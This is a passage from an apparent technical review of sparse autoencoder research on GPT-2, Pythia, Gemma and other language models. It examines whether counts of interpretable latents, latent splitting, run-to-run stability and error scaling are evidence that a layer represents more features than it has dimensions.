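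The theorem is of limited use for counting a model's features. It assumes that a sparse dictionary exists, and Peng and colleagues study dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, so the theorem cannot be evidence that a model has such a dictionary. It also does not cover alternative dictionaries that have more latents than the model has features and at least as many active at once. If GPT-2 small had only 500 features at some layer, an SAE with 24,576 latents could be such an alternative.

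Peng and colleagues proved that when a dictionary is too small to hold every feature, near-optimal training recovers the most common features first. The result covers features that are sufficiently common compared with all the features beyond the dictionary's size combined. It assumes that the number of active latents matches the data and that no feature always occurs with another, although a variant of the theorem allows for hierarchies. The theorem predicts that small SAEs should share many directions with larger ones. The researchers tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors. They found that about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. This fits the idea of a fixed set of features, though it doesn't show that the shared directions are those features.

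The theorem on small dictionaries also assumes that training comes close to the best possible dictionary. For some kinds of SAE, even the best dictionary may not match the true features. Shi and colleagues report that Cui and colleagues solved for the optimal SAE in several settings and found that it matched the true features only when those features were extremely sparse. They also cite a guarantee by Chen and colleagues (2025) for a modified SAE, which holds if the activations arise in a specified way. Nobody has shown that GPT-2's activations meet the conditions of any of these theorems.

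### When features occur together

Most of the toy experiments use independent features, but in real text "Christmas" and "December" often appear together. Elhage and colleagues tried small groups of correlated features. Training gave the features in a group perpendicular directions when the model had enough dimensions, similar directions when it had fewer, and a single shared direction when it had very few. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

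Prieto and colleagues repeated the toy experiment with correlations from real text. Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. For each passage, a word's feature is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The network is the same ReLU model, which estimates feature i as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum over the other features j is the interference. When the features are independent, this interference is noise, and training either keeps it small or makes it negative so that the ReLU removes it. Interference between correlated features can carry information. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, the presence of "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", which usually makes that estimate more accurate.

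Words connected with the Beatles show the effect. When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network barely reconstructed it. On real passages, R² for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames was above 0.5. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. When those words appeared without "Beatles", the negative constant and the ReLU suppressed the false reading of "Beatles".

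Correlated features can also exceed the limit of m/d on the average R² of linear readouts. If d features are all linear combinations of the same m numbers, a linear readout can recover every feature from m dimensions. This satisfies both conditions for superposition, and the packing degree is above 1, but the layer holds only m independent quantities. A high packing degree is therefore more impressive for independent features than for correlated ones.

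In Prieto and colleagues' network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough to recover the 522 most frequent words at a lenient accuracy threshold of 0.5. Another 4,073 words passed only with a nonlinear readout, bringing the total to 5.7 words per dimension. As in the two-feature example, recovering more words than dimensions required the nonlinear readout.

These experiments change what we should expect superposition to look like in a language model. In the original toy model, features spread out to keep interference low. In the word model, related words formed clusters, and the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighboring months often appear in the same passages. The clusters were clear at 200 dimensions and faint at 800, but adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, brought them back at 800. Removing interference with a ReLU requires a direction of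 about length one for every feature, so the squared weights add up to about d. Using the correlations instead requires a total of only about m, so the penalty is smaller.

Superposition therefore does not require feature directions to be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues also concluded from theory that feature directions can even all point almost the same way, as long as each readout is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. So clusters of similar dictionary directions in an SAE are not evidence against superposition.

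Circles and other regular shapes can also arise without superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on the 1,000 largest cities in the United States to give the relative positions of pairs, such as Seattle being northwest of Denver. The cities' vectors contained a map of the country, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. No two cities were correlated in the data. The network had represented two quantities, the coordinates, and plotting one against the other produced the map. Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two cases by checking whether the shape matches how often the features occur together, as it does for the months. They have not yet applied this check to a language model.

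## What sparse autoencoders found in GPT-2 and other language models

Researchers don't know a language model's features, so they judge an SAE by how easily people can interpret its latents, how accurately it rebuilds the activations, and whether simpler methods find the same structure. The studies that established the method date from 2023 and early 2024, and most used small models.

### Latents and neurons in a one-layer transformer

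Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP of their one-layer transformer, with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. Because the model has only one layer, a latent's effect on the next-token prediction is nearly linear, so they could calculate which tokens each latent makes more likely.

"Towards Monosemanticity" focuses on an SAE with 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 were inactive on all 100 million test examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. That leaves 3,636 latents, about seven per neuron.

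The researchers examined in detail four latents that respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew. They picked these because simple rules can identify such text without the SAE. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent was active. That share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when it was strongly active. The latent was not active on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where a different latent was active.

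The model also uses the direction. When the researchers removed the latent's contribution from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When they held a latent at a high value, the model generated text that matched the latent's description.

No single neuron matches the Arabic latent. Among the 20 strongest examples for each of the 512 neurons, the researchers found just one piece of Arabic text. The neuron whose activity was most similar to the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's dictionary direction has sizable weights on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. Other latents also matched their closest neurons poorly, with correlations of 0.18 for the base64 latent and 0.1 for the Hebrew latent.

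These four latents are good evidence that the model stores information along directions that mix many neurons. But four directions in a 512-dimensional space could all be perpendicular, so they don't show that the model has more features than dimensions.

The four latents were also easy cases, so the researchers checked how clear an ordinary latent is. One of them rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater saw examples from the whole range of each unit's activity, because a polysemantic neuron can look clear in its strongest examples alone. The researchers considered a score above 8 quite interpretable, while a score of 0 meant that the rater could not even guess what the unit represented. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

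Relying on a single rater who is also an author is a weakness, but automated tests gave similar results. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each unit and then used it to predict the unit's activity on new text. Its predictions were much better for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to predict which tokens a unit makes more likely, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance would give 50%.

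The descriptions of the latents fitted strong activations better than weak ones. Bricken and colleagues suggested that some dictionary directions might lie at a slight angle to the directions they were looking for. If so, an SAE could have an interpretable latent for a feature and still give the wrong value for that feature.

To see how much of this structure comes from the text itself, the researchers shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and trained another SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. This suggests that training gives the activations structure that the tokens alone do not provide. The researchers judged the shuffled model by inspection, though, whereas later studies of random networks used numerical scores.

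### Comparisons with PCA, ICA and random directions

Outperforming neurons is a fairly weak test of SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues also compared SAE directions with those found by PCA and ICA, random directions, and the individual dimensions of the residual stream. They mainly studied the residual streams of two open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions respectively.

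An automated score measured how well a written description of a latent predicted its activity. GPT-4 wrote the description after reading five pieces of text on which the latent was strongly active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on ten other pieces, five with strong activity and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A latent that GPT-4 described as responding to the letter W scored 0.55, and one it described as responding to legal terms scored 0.19.

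In a comparison of 150 directions from each method, with two latents per dimension in the SAE, the SAE latents scored far higher than the alternatives in early layers. This advantage shrank with depth. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the SAE was barely better than the alternatives in the final layer. SAEs may work less well there, but the scoring method may also be responsible, because a description of the input text captures little about a latent whose main role is to influence the output. ICA did this well despite having less data than the SAE, which fits Liu and Han's later finding that ICA is competitive.

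SAEs also had an advantage over PCA in an experiment on model behavior. Cunningham and colleagues gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", in which the model should supply a name mentioned earlier. They also ran the model on a version of each sentence with a different name, and copied the values of selected latents from that run into the run on the original sentence. Changing the prediction by a given amount took fewer latents than principal components. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so it seems to come from sparsity rather than from having more directions to choose from.

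In their appendices, Cunningham and colleagues report that SAEs with fewer latents than dimensions, including one with half as many, had interpretability scores as high as those of larger SAEs. A high average score therefore cannot be evidence that features outnumber dimensions. The larger SAEs did reconstruct the activations more accurately, and the researchers concluded that these SAEs would explain more of the model.

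The other result concerns MLP layers, where many latents never activated. In one dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents may have been active enough to score, so there may have been fewer usable latents than neurons. Only the early layers were clear exceptions. Where this happens, feature counts can't be used to argue for superposition, because the SAE has too few live latents. The researchers treated this as a problem with training, which is plausible because Bricken and colleagues got thousands of live latents from an MLP layer with far more data and a procedure for reviving dead latents.

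Cunningham and colleagues also looked for a natural number of active latents per token. They varied the SAE's sparsity penalty and found that the reconstruction error changed smoothly. If there were one correct sparse description of the activations, the error might have fallen quickly until the SAE used the right number of latents, and then leveled off. They took the smooth change as some evidence that no single decomposition is correct, but wrote that confirming this would require many more experiments.

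The reconstructions were also fairly rough. Replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with them raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, which means that the average probability it assigned to the correct token fell from about 1 in 25 to about 1 in 40.

### GPT-2 small, layer by layer

Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small differ from layer to layer. The table gives results from *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* for five of the 12 layers. The model's normal loss is about 3.3.

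| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Live latents | Loss with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12.2 | 80% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 25.8 | 86% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.9% | 49.7 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.1% | 71.1 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59.2 | 100% | 3.57 |

Even at layer 9, where L0 is highest, the average latent is active on only about one token in 350. Each SAE takes as input the residual stream just before the layer it is named after. At layer 0, this input therefore depends only on the token and its position, so the 80% of latents that are live there describe the model's vocabulary rather than anything computed from the text.

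The increase in L0 might mean that later layers represent more features at once. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, the training report for these SAEs, raises the possibility that the number of features grows with depth, and suggests training larger SAEs on later layers. But the training method could also produce the increase. Activation vectors get longer in later layers, and doubling a vector's length quadruples the squared error but only doubles the L1 penalty. Bloom used the same penalty weight at every layer, so the penalty counted for less relative to the error in later layers.

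These SAEs also work well only on short texts. According to Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB*, the layer 6 SAE was trained on passages of 128 tokens, whereas GPT-2 can read 1,024. Another researcher tested two of the SAEs on longer passages and got a loss of 6.45 at layer 1 and 4.38 at layer 7, compared with Bloom's 3.33 and 3.45. The researcher replicated Bloom's results after limiting the test to 128 tokens. The premise that an SAE reconstructs activations accurately therefore holds for these SAEs only at positions like those in training. If the latents were simply the model's features, they should work better than this further into a text.

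Other groups trained SAEs on GPT-2 small at about the same time. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* lists five sets of SAEs from February to July 2024, including Bloom's. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports interpretable latents in the attention outputs of every layer, and its SAEs often recovered more than 80% of the loss.

Gao and colleagues tested whether SAEs for GPT-2 small find properties that people would expect a model to represent. They collected 61 classification tasks, including sentiment and language identification, and found the single latent that best predicted the label for each task. These latents did substantially better than the best individual dimensions of the residual stream. Part of this advantage could come from choosing among thousands of latents rather than 768 dimensions. The test also covers only 61 properties, so it leaves most of the dictionary unexamined.

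### Measuring sparsity against control data

Interpretability ratings depend on who or what writes the descriptions. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, instead measured how well a sparse sum of directions fits the activations. They used an iterative dictionary-learning algorithm rather than an SAE, with a similar objective. Their preferred measure is

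normalized loss = (squared error + λ × sum of coefficients) / (λ × largest coefficient)

with each quantity averaged over the data. The coefficients are the strengths of the directions in the sum, and λ has the same role as in an SAE's loss. If the reconstruction is perfect, λ cancels and the measure is the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest one. Five equally strong directions would give a value of 5. Reconstruction errors raise the value, so a dictionary can't get a good score by leaving out most of the vector.

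They first checked the measure on artificial 256-dimensional vectors, each the sum of a few of 1,024 random directions and some noise. The measure closely matched the true number of active directions, weighted by strength, up to about 20. It also clearly separated these vectors from three kinds of control vectors: normally distributed vectors, vectors with a few extreme lengths, and vectors whose entries had equal size and random signs.

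Deng and colleagues then applied the measure to token embeddings from GPT-2 and other models. The values were much lower than for normally distributed data, as expected if the embeddings were sparse sums. The algorithm broke GPT-2's embedding of "season" into directions for television and radio shows, seasons of the year, and lengths of time. These directions separate the word's meanings naturally, whereas the tokens closest to the original embedding were much more mixed.

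For GPT-2, the researchers tested only the embeddings. They measured later layers in four small versions of BERT, an older Google language model that reads a whole passage at once. Every layer was sparse by their measure. The values were lowest at the start and dropped again near the end.

The measure gives little information about the total number of features. Its results on the artificial data barely changed when the researchers doubled the dictionary from eight directions per dimension to 16, although the data contained only four per dimension. This makes it a reliable measure of sparsity when the number of features is unknown. All the sparse artificial data had at least four times as many directions as dimensions, so the experiment included no sparse case without superposition. In such a case, with 256 perpendicular directions and five equally strong ones active at a time, a good fit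 would also give a value of about 5.

### Larger models

These early experiments were small by current standards. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, even though the researchers had trained the SAEs only on text. Gao and colleagues report that about 12 million latents in the largest of these SAEs were live. Their own SAE for GPT-4 was smaller but had more live latents, about 15 million.

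The newest open collections cover more models and layers with smaller dictionaries. Google DeepMind (2025) released one for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025. It has SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of five models, with up to about a million latents (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen models, with 32,000 to 128,000 latents per SAE.

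These projects show that the method isn't limited to very small language models, and that millions of latents can stay active on real text. But as with Bloom's SAEs, the researchers chose the dictionary sizes. McDougall and colleagues used the same range of sizes for every Gemma 3 model, although the largest has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. For two Qwen models with 2,048 dimensions, *Qwen-Scope* includes SAEs with 16 and 64 latents per dimension.

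### Interpretable latents and distinct features

Together, human ratings, automated scores and Deng and colleagues' measure are strong evidence of sparse, interpretable structure that mostly doesn't appear in individual neurons or principal components. But each rating covers only one latent, so the ratings don't test whether each latent is a distinct feature.

An SAE's dictionary could have twice as many latents without any change in the language model. Each latent could be replaced by two with the same dictionary direction, each active on half of the original latent's contexts. The reconstruction and L0 would stay the same, and the average interpretability score might hardly change, since two narrow latents can be as easy to describe as one broad one.

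Automated scores can hide such a split. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well, although it covers many contexts where the latent is inactive. A second latent for "stop" in other contexts could get the same description, which could also score well. They warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

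Researchers can look for differences between similar latents by hand. In Bricken and colleagues' SAE with 4,096 latents, three respond to base64. One is active mainly on letters and another on single digits. The digit latent makes another digit much less likely to come next, because two adjacent digits would usually have formed one token. The third latent responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. These differences are some reason to count the three separately, although all of them could be parts of one broader base64 feature. The researchers examined only a few cases this way, far short of the 513 distinct features that the count argument requires in their model.

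## How the count changes with dictionary size and training run

In SAEs trained on GPT-2, the number of latents kept growing with the dictionary at every size researchers tried, and the latents from separate training runs matched only partly. If a layer of GPT-2 small had a definite number of features and an SAE gave each one its own latent, extra latents beyond some dictionary size would instead stay inactive or do nothing for the reconstruction, and SAEs trained from different random starting points would end up with the same latents.

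### Splitting and missing information

An SAE with a larger dictionary often has several narrow latents where a smaller SAE has one broad latent. Researchers call this feature splitting, although the units that split are latents. For example, a smaller SAE for Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model had one base64 latent, while a larger SAE for the same model had three.

A larger dictionary may also contain latents for things the smaller one missed. To tell the two cases apart, Leask and colleagues used their eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the smaller SAE already had that information and the combined SAE was adding it twice. Latents usually lowered the error if their cosine similarity with every dictionary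 direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and usually raised it otherwise.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest. Adding these 657 to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smallest SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The other 879 latents did have a close counterpart. Because the smallest SAE has only 768 latents, some of the 879 must share a counterpart, as splitting would predict.

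So 768 latents were too few, but this doesn't mean the layer has more than 768 features. Latents cannot be negative, so a feature that takes both positive and negative values needs two of them. A layer with 768 perpendicular features of this kind would need 1,536 latents.

The errors of the full set show no size at which the dictionary is complete:

| Latents | Average active per token | Squared error | Change from previous size |
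|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | – |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | −18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | −15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | −14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | −10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | −9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | −9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | −6% |

The number of latents active per token hardly changes in dictionaries of 3,072 latents or more, so the lower errors come from having more latents to choose from. The improvements get smaller as the dictionary grows, but the error is still falling at 98,304 latents.

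### Latents as compounds

A larger dictionary can also gain latents by merging features that a smaller one represents separately. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE might use six latents, with two active for a blue square. A larger one might use nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The larger SAE has more latents even though the network's features are the same.

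To look for such compounds in GPT-2, they trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 dictionary directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. It rebuilt each direction from an average of four of its own 2,304 directions. The meta-SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It split the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini used descriptions of a latent's components to pick the right latent from five options. It was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

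The 2,304 component directions explain 55.47% of the variance of the large SAE's 49,152 latent directions. If both sets were random, the best four of 2,304 directions would explain only about 5% of a typical direction in 768 dimensions. The components also resemble the latents of an SAE with 3,072 latents trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the components with their nearest equivalents from an ordinary SAE of similar size, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. Many latents in the large SAE are therefore at least partly combinations of directions that a small SAE already has, so 49,152 probably overstates the number of separate features.

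The experiment doesn't reduce the number of features to 2,304, though. The components leave almost 45% of the variance unexplained, and the unexplained part may matter. For example, a model that represented Einstein only as a famous German scientist could not tell him from Max Planck. The researchers also chose 2,304, as they chose the other dictionary sizes. Even 2,304 is three times the width of the residual stream, so the layer would still use superposition if every component were a feature.

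It is also unclear whether small dictionaries contain the simpler units, because Peng and colleagues found compounds in a small one. One latent in their SAE with 4,096 latents, trained on a Google text-embedding model, responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They could approximate its direction as a sum of directions from an SAE with 131,072 latents, where the films and the electrical devices had their own latents.

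The same researchers found that splitting can reverse. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to words that start with "a", including 88% of those that start with "ap". With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent responded to only 34% of the "ap" words, because another latent responded to most of them instead. In much larger dictionaries, a general latent for "a" returned. The drop disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents per input as the largest ones. Some splitting may therefore result from too tight a limit on active latents, rather than from anything in the language model.

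### Agreement between training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer's output in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The SAEs saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers paired latents one to one across the SAEs to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using dictionary directions. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both pairings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B.

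Chance can't explain the matches, since random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. But across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each SAE appeared in none of the others, or roughly 103,000 latents in total. Some of these had clear descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Someone who pooled the interpretable latents from several runs would therefore get a higher count with each added run, even though the language model stayed the same.

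Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tracked individual latents across 96 SAE training runs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and a TopK encoder that kept 64 active per token. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that at least 95% of the other runs contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of the other runs.

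Unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". Removing them did little harm. The researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the unstable latents' lower activity, but removing the stable ones still did far more harm to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. With longer training, the share of unstable latents fell, then leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

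The unstable latents have some structure. Gerasimov and colleagues used effective rank, which gives less weight to dimensions that contribute little, to measure how many dimensions their directions fill. The unstable directions filled about 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large samples of stable ones. The main dimensions from one run also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs. Different runs seem to find the same region of the space but divide it up differently.

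Several sets of directions may reconstruct such a region equally well, as with two normally distributed features in a plane, so the starting weights determine which set the SAE learns. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly argues that when a group of latents is active together, an SAE may have some freedom to exchange one set of directions for another. Such a region has a definite number of dimensions but not necessarily a definite number of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they have not shown that this causes every unstable latent.

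Counting only the stable latents removes this ambiguity, but the count still grows. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared dictionary sizes at layer 7, the stable share barely moved:

| Latents | Stable share | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 44.7% | about 7,300 |
| 32,768 | 44.0% | about 14,400 |
| 65,536 | 43.2% | about 28,300 |

Even the lowest of these numbers is more than nine times the width. These counts are better evidence for superposition than the raw dictionary size because they leave out latents that depend on the starting weights. But an SAE that splits one feature into the same parts in every run would also produce stable latents.

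Agreement also depends on the training method. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs with an L1 penalty, and 94% of latents had a match in another SAE of the same size. At layer 7, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable in L1 SAEs, compared with 52% in TopK SAEs with about as many active latents. But the L1 SAEs explained less of the variance, at 83% compared with 89%.

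The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with these smaller amounts of data, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same latents.

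### How quickly the error falls

Gao and colleagues looked at how reconstruction error depends on dictionary size when the number of active latents stays fixed. They trained SAEs until the error stopped improving and fitted a curve of the form

error = A·n^(−α) + e

Here n is the number of latents, A sets the scale, α measures how quickly extra latents help, and e is a constant that remains however large n becomes. α was about 0.26 for GPT-2 small, but only 0.04 for random vectors of 768 numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

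Leaving the constant aside, doubling the dictionary cuts the error by about 16% on GPT-2 and by less than 3% on the random vectors. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents on GPT-2 and would take more than 30 million times as many on the random vectors. Random vectors have no preferred directions, so each new latent helps only with the few vectors that lie near it. The much steeper curve for GPT-2 means that its activations have structure a dictionary can learn.

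The curve doesn't show how many features make up this structure. If GPT-2 had 5,000 equally common features and the SAE found them all, the error should stop falling at about 5,000 latents. The fitted curve has no abrupt change of this kind. A long list of increasingly rare features could produce a smooth curve, but so could splitting a short list into ever finer features. Activations would also be easier to reconstruct than random vectors if they consisted of a few hundred sparse features on perpendicular directions, or if they varied mainly in 50 of the 768 dimensions.

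The constant term surprised Gao and colleagues, because an unlimited dictionary can reconstruct any vector. In their fit for GPT-4, it is about 20% of the variance when 32 latents are active. They suggested that activations may contain several kinds of structure, including some noise, which a dictionary would reduce so slowly that it appears constant in the fit.

### One circle, many latents

Another possible source of the constant is curvature. Leask and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2024), who found a group of GPT-2 latents that together place the days of the week around a circle. The months form a similar circle. An SAE can divide such a circle among many latents, as it can with the curve from the counting task.

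Suppose that activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and that an SAE uses one active latent per token, with its dictionary directions evenly spaced around the circle. The reconstruction error depends on the angle between the activation and the nearest direction, and averages 5.0% of the squared length with 8 latents, 1.3% with 16 and 0.3% with 32. Each doubling cuts the error by roughly a factor of four, so an SAE can always reduce it by adding narrower latents, even though the activations occupy only two dimensions. Four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, would reconstruct the circle perfectly, but two would usually be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

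Such latents would also pass the test of agreement between runs. With eight latents on the circle, no point is more than 22.5 degrees from a dictionary direction. Every latent would therefore have a counterpart in another run with a cosine of at least 0.92, well above the threshold of 0.7, wherever that run's latents fell on the circle. This means a stable latent can be an arbitrary slice of a curved feature. On surfaces with more dimensions, neighboring latents can lie further apart, and their directions may not match between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Bhalla and colleagues argue that differences between runs should be expected, because a concept with several dimensions can have several valid sets of SAE directions.

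In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape of the activations predicts how well SAEs reconstruct them. They used 844 existing SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. At each layer they estimated the activations' curvature and intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways an activation can vary within a small neighborhood. Together with two related measures, these predicted how quickly reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, even at layers left out of the fit. A layer's depth alone did not predict this reliably.

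Intrinsic dimension and curvature are hard to separate in a language model, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. There, intrinsic dimension determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The constant term also varied with curvature at the few Gemma layers with enough dictionary sizes to estimate it. This supports curvature as one source of Gao and colleagues' constant, although the evidence from Gemma is a correlation across layers, most of which had only two dictionary sizes in common.

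Curved features do not rule out superposition. If GPT-2 had 500 independent circles at one layer, they would need 1,000 dimensions to avoid overlap, but the residual stream has only 768. The number to compare with 768 would then be how many dimensions the features need, which can't be read directly from an SAE's latents.

### An effective number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a measure that doesn't count every latent equally. They add up each latent's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives latent i a share pᵢ. They then compute

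H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = e^H

H is the entropy of the shares, and F is the "effective" number of features. If ten latents have equal shares, F is 10. If one latent accounts for nearly all the activity, F is close to 1. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, N. A value above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

The table applies this to a layer with two neurons. The last row shows the SAE from the row above after its most active latent has split into equal halves.

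| Shares of total activity | F | F/N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4.16 | 2.08 |

The split raises the measure from 1.28 to 2.08 without any change in the network. If every latent split evenly, F would double. The measure is less sensitive than a raw count to rarely active latents, but splitting still inflates it.

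In toy models with known features, Bereska and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between their measure and the true degree of superposition. They also report that the measure levels off as the dictionary grows, provided the sparsity penalty is suitable. But the result depends on the choice of penalty, and in a language model there are no known features to check it against. When they applied the measure to Pythia-70M, it peaked in the early MLP layers and then declined. Such differences between layers are probably more reliable than the absolute values, as long as the SAEs split features to a similar degree at each layer.

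Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could hold the features without interference. This interpretation comes from a theorem about compressing a sequence of symbols, which doesn't carry over directly to features that are active at the same time. For example, two independent features with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an F of 1.38, but a linear readout needs two dimensions to recover both values exactly. Computing F also doesn't test whether any readout can recover the features. F/N is therefore a measure of how evenly an SAE spreads its activity over its latents, not a packing degree. An F/N above 1 is evidence of superposition only if those latents are distinct features.

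## Tests on synthetic data where the features are known

Researchers don't know GPT-2's true features, so they cannot check SAE latents against them. They can make this check with synthetic activation vectors, which they build by adding up feature directions they choose. SAEs trained on such vectors sometimes return more latents than the vectors have dimensions, even though the data contains no superposition. When the data does contain superposition, SAEs sometimes miss nearly all the features.

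### Colors and shapes

Leask and colleagues' example of colors and shapes can be solved exactly. Suppose a layer has 20 dimensions and represents ten colors and ten shapes, each as a direction of length one that is perpendicular to all the others. Every input has one color and one shape, so each activation vector is c + s, the sum of a color direction and a shape direction. The layer has as many features as dimensions and none of the features overlap, so it does not use superposition.

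A dictionary with 20 latents, one for each color and one for each shape, reconstructs these vectors exactly. Two latents are active on each input, each with a value of 1, so the L1 penalty (the sum of the latents' values) is 2.

A dictionary with 100 latents, one for each combination, is also exact. The latent for blue squares has the dictionary direction (c + s)/√2, where c is blue, s is square, and dividing by √2 keeps the length at one. Its value is

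z = ReLU(√2(c + s)·x − √2)

| Input | (c + s)·x | z |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 2 | √2 |
| Blue circle or red square | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle | 0 | 0 |

On a blue square, this is the only active latent, and it reconstructs the whole vector: √2 × (c + s)/√2 = c + s. The L1 norm of the activations is √2, or about 1.41, so training with an L1 penalty favors the dictionary of combinations. A TopK SAE limited to one active latent also needs the combinations to reconstruct the vector exactly. With a limit of two, both dictionaries give exact reconstructions, so training doesn't favor either.

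An SAE trained on this layer could therefore have five interpretable latents per dimension and reconstruct every vector perfectly with one latent active. This layer has no superposition, so finding more interpretable latents than dimensions does not prove that a layer uses superposition.

Three attributes with 29 values each give 87 perpendicular features but 24,389 combinations, almost as many as the 24,576 latents in one of Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small. An SAE with one latent per combination would have only one latent active per token, far fewer than Bloom's, and many combinations would be too rare in real text to get a latent. The example is not a realistic model of GPT-2, but if an SAE learned latents for even some combinations, counting its latents would still overstate the number of features.

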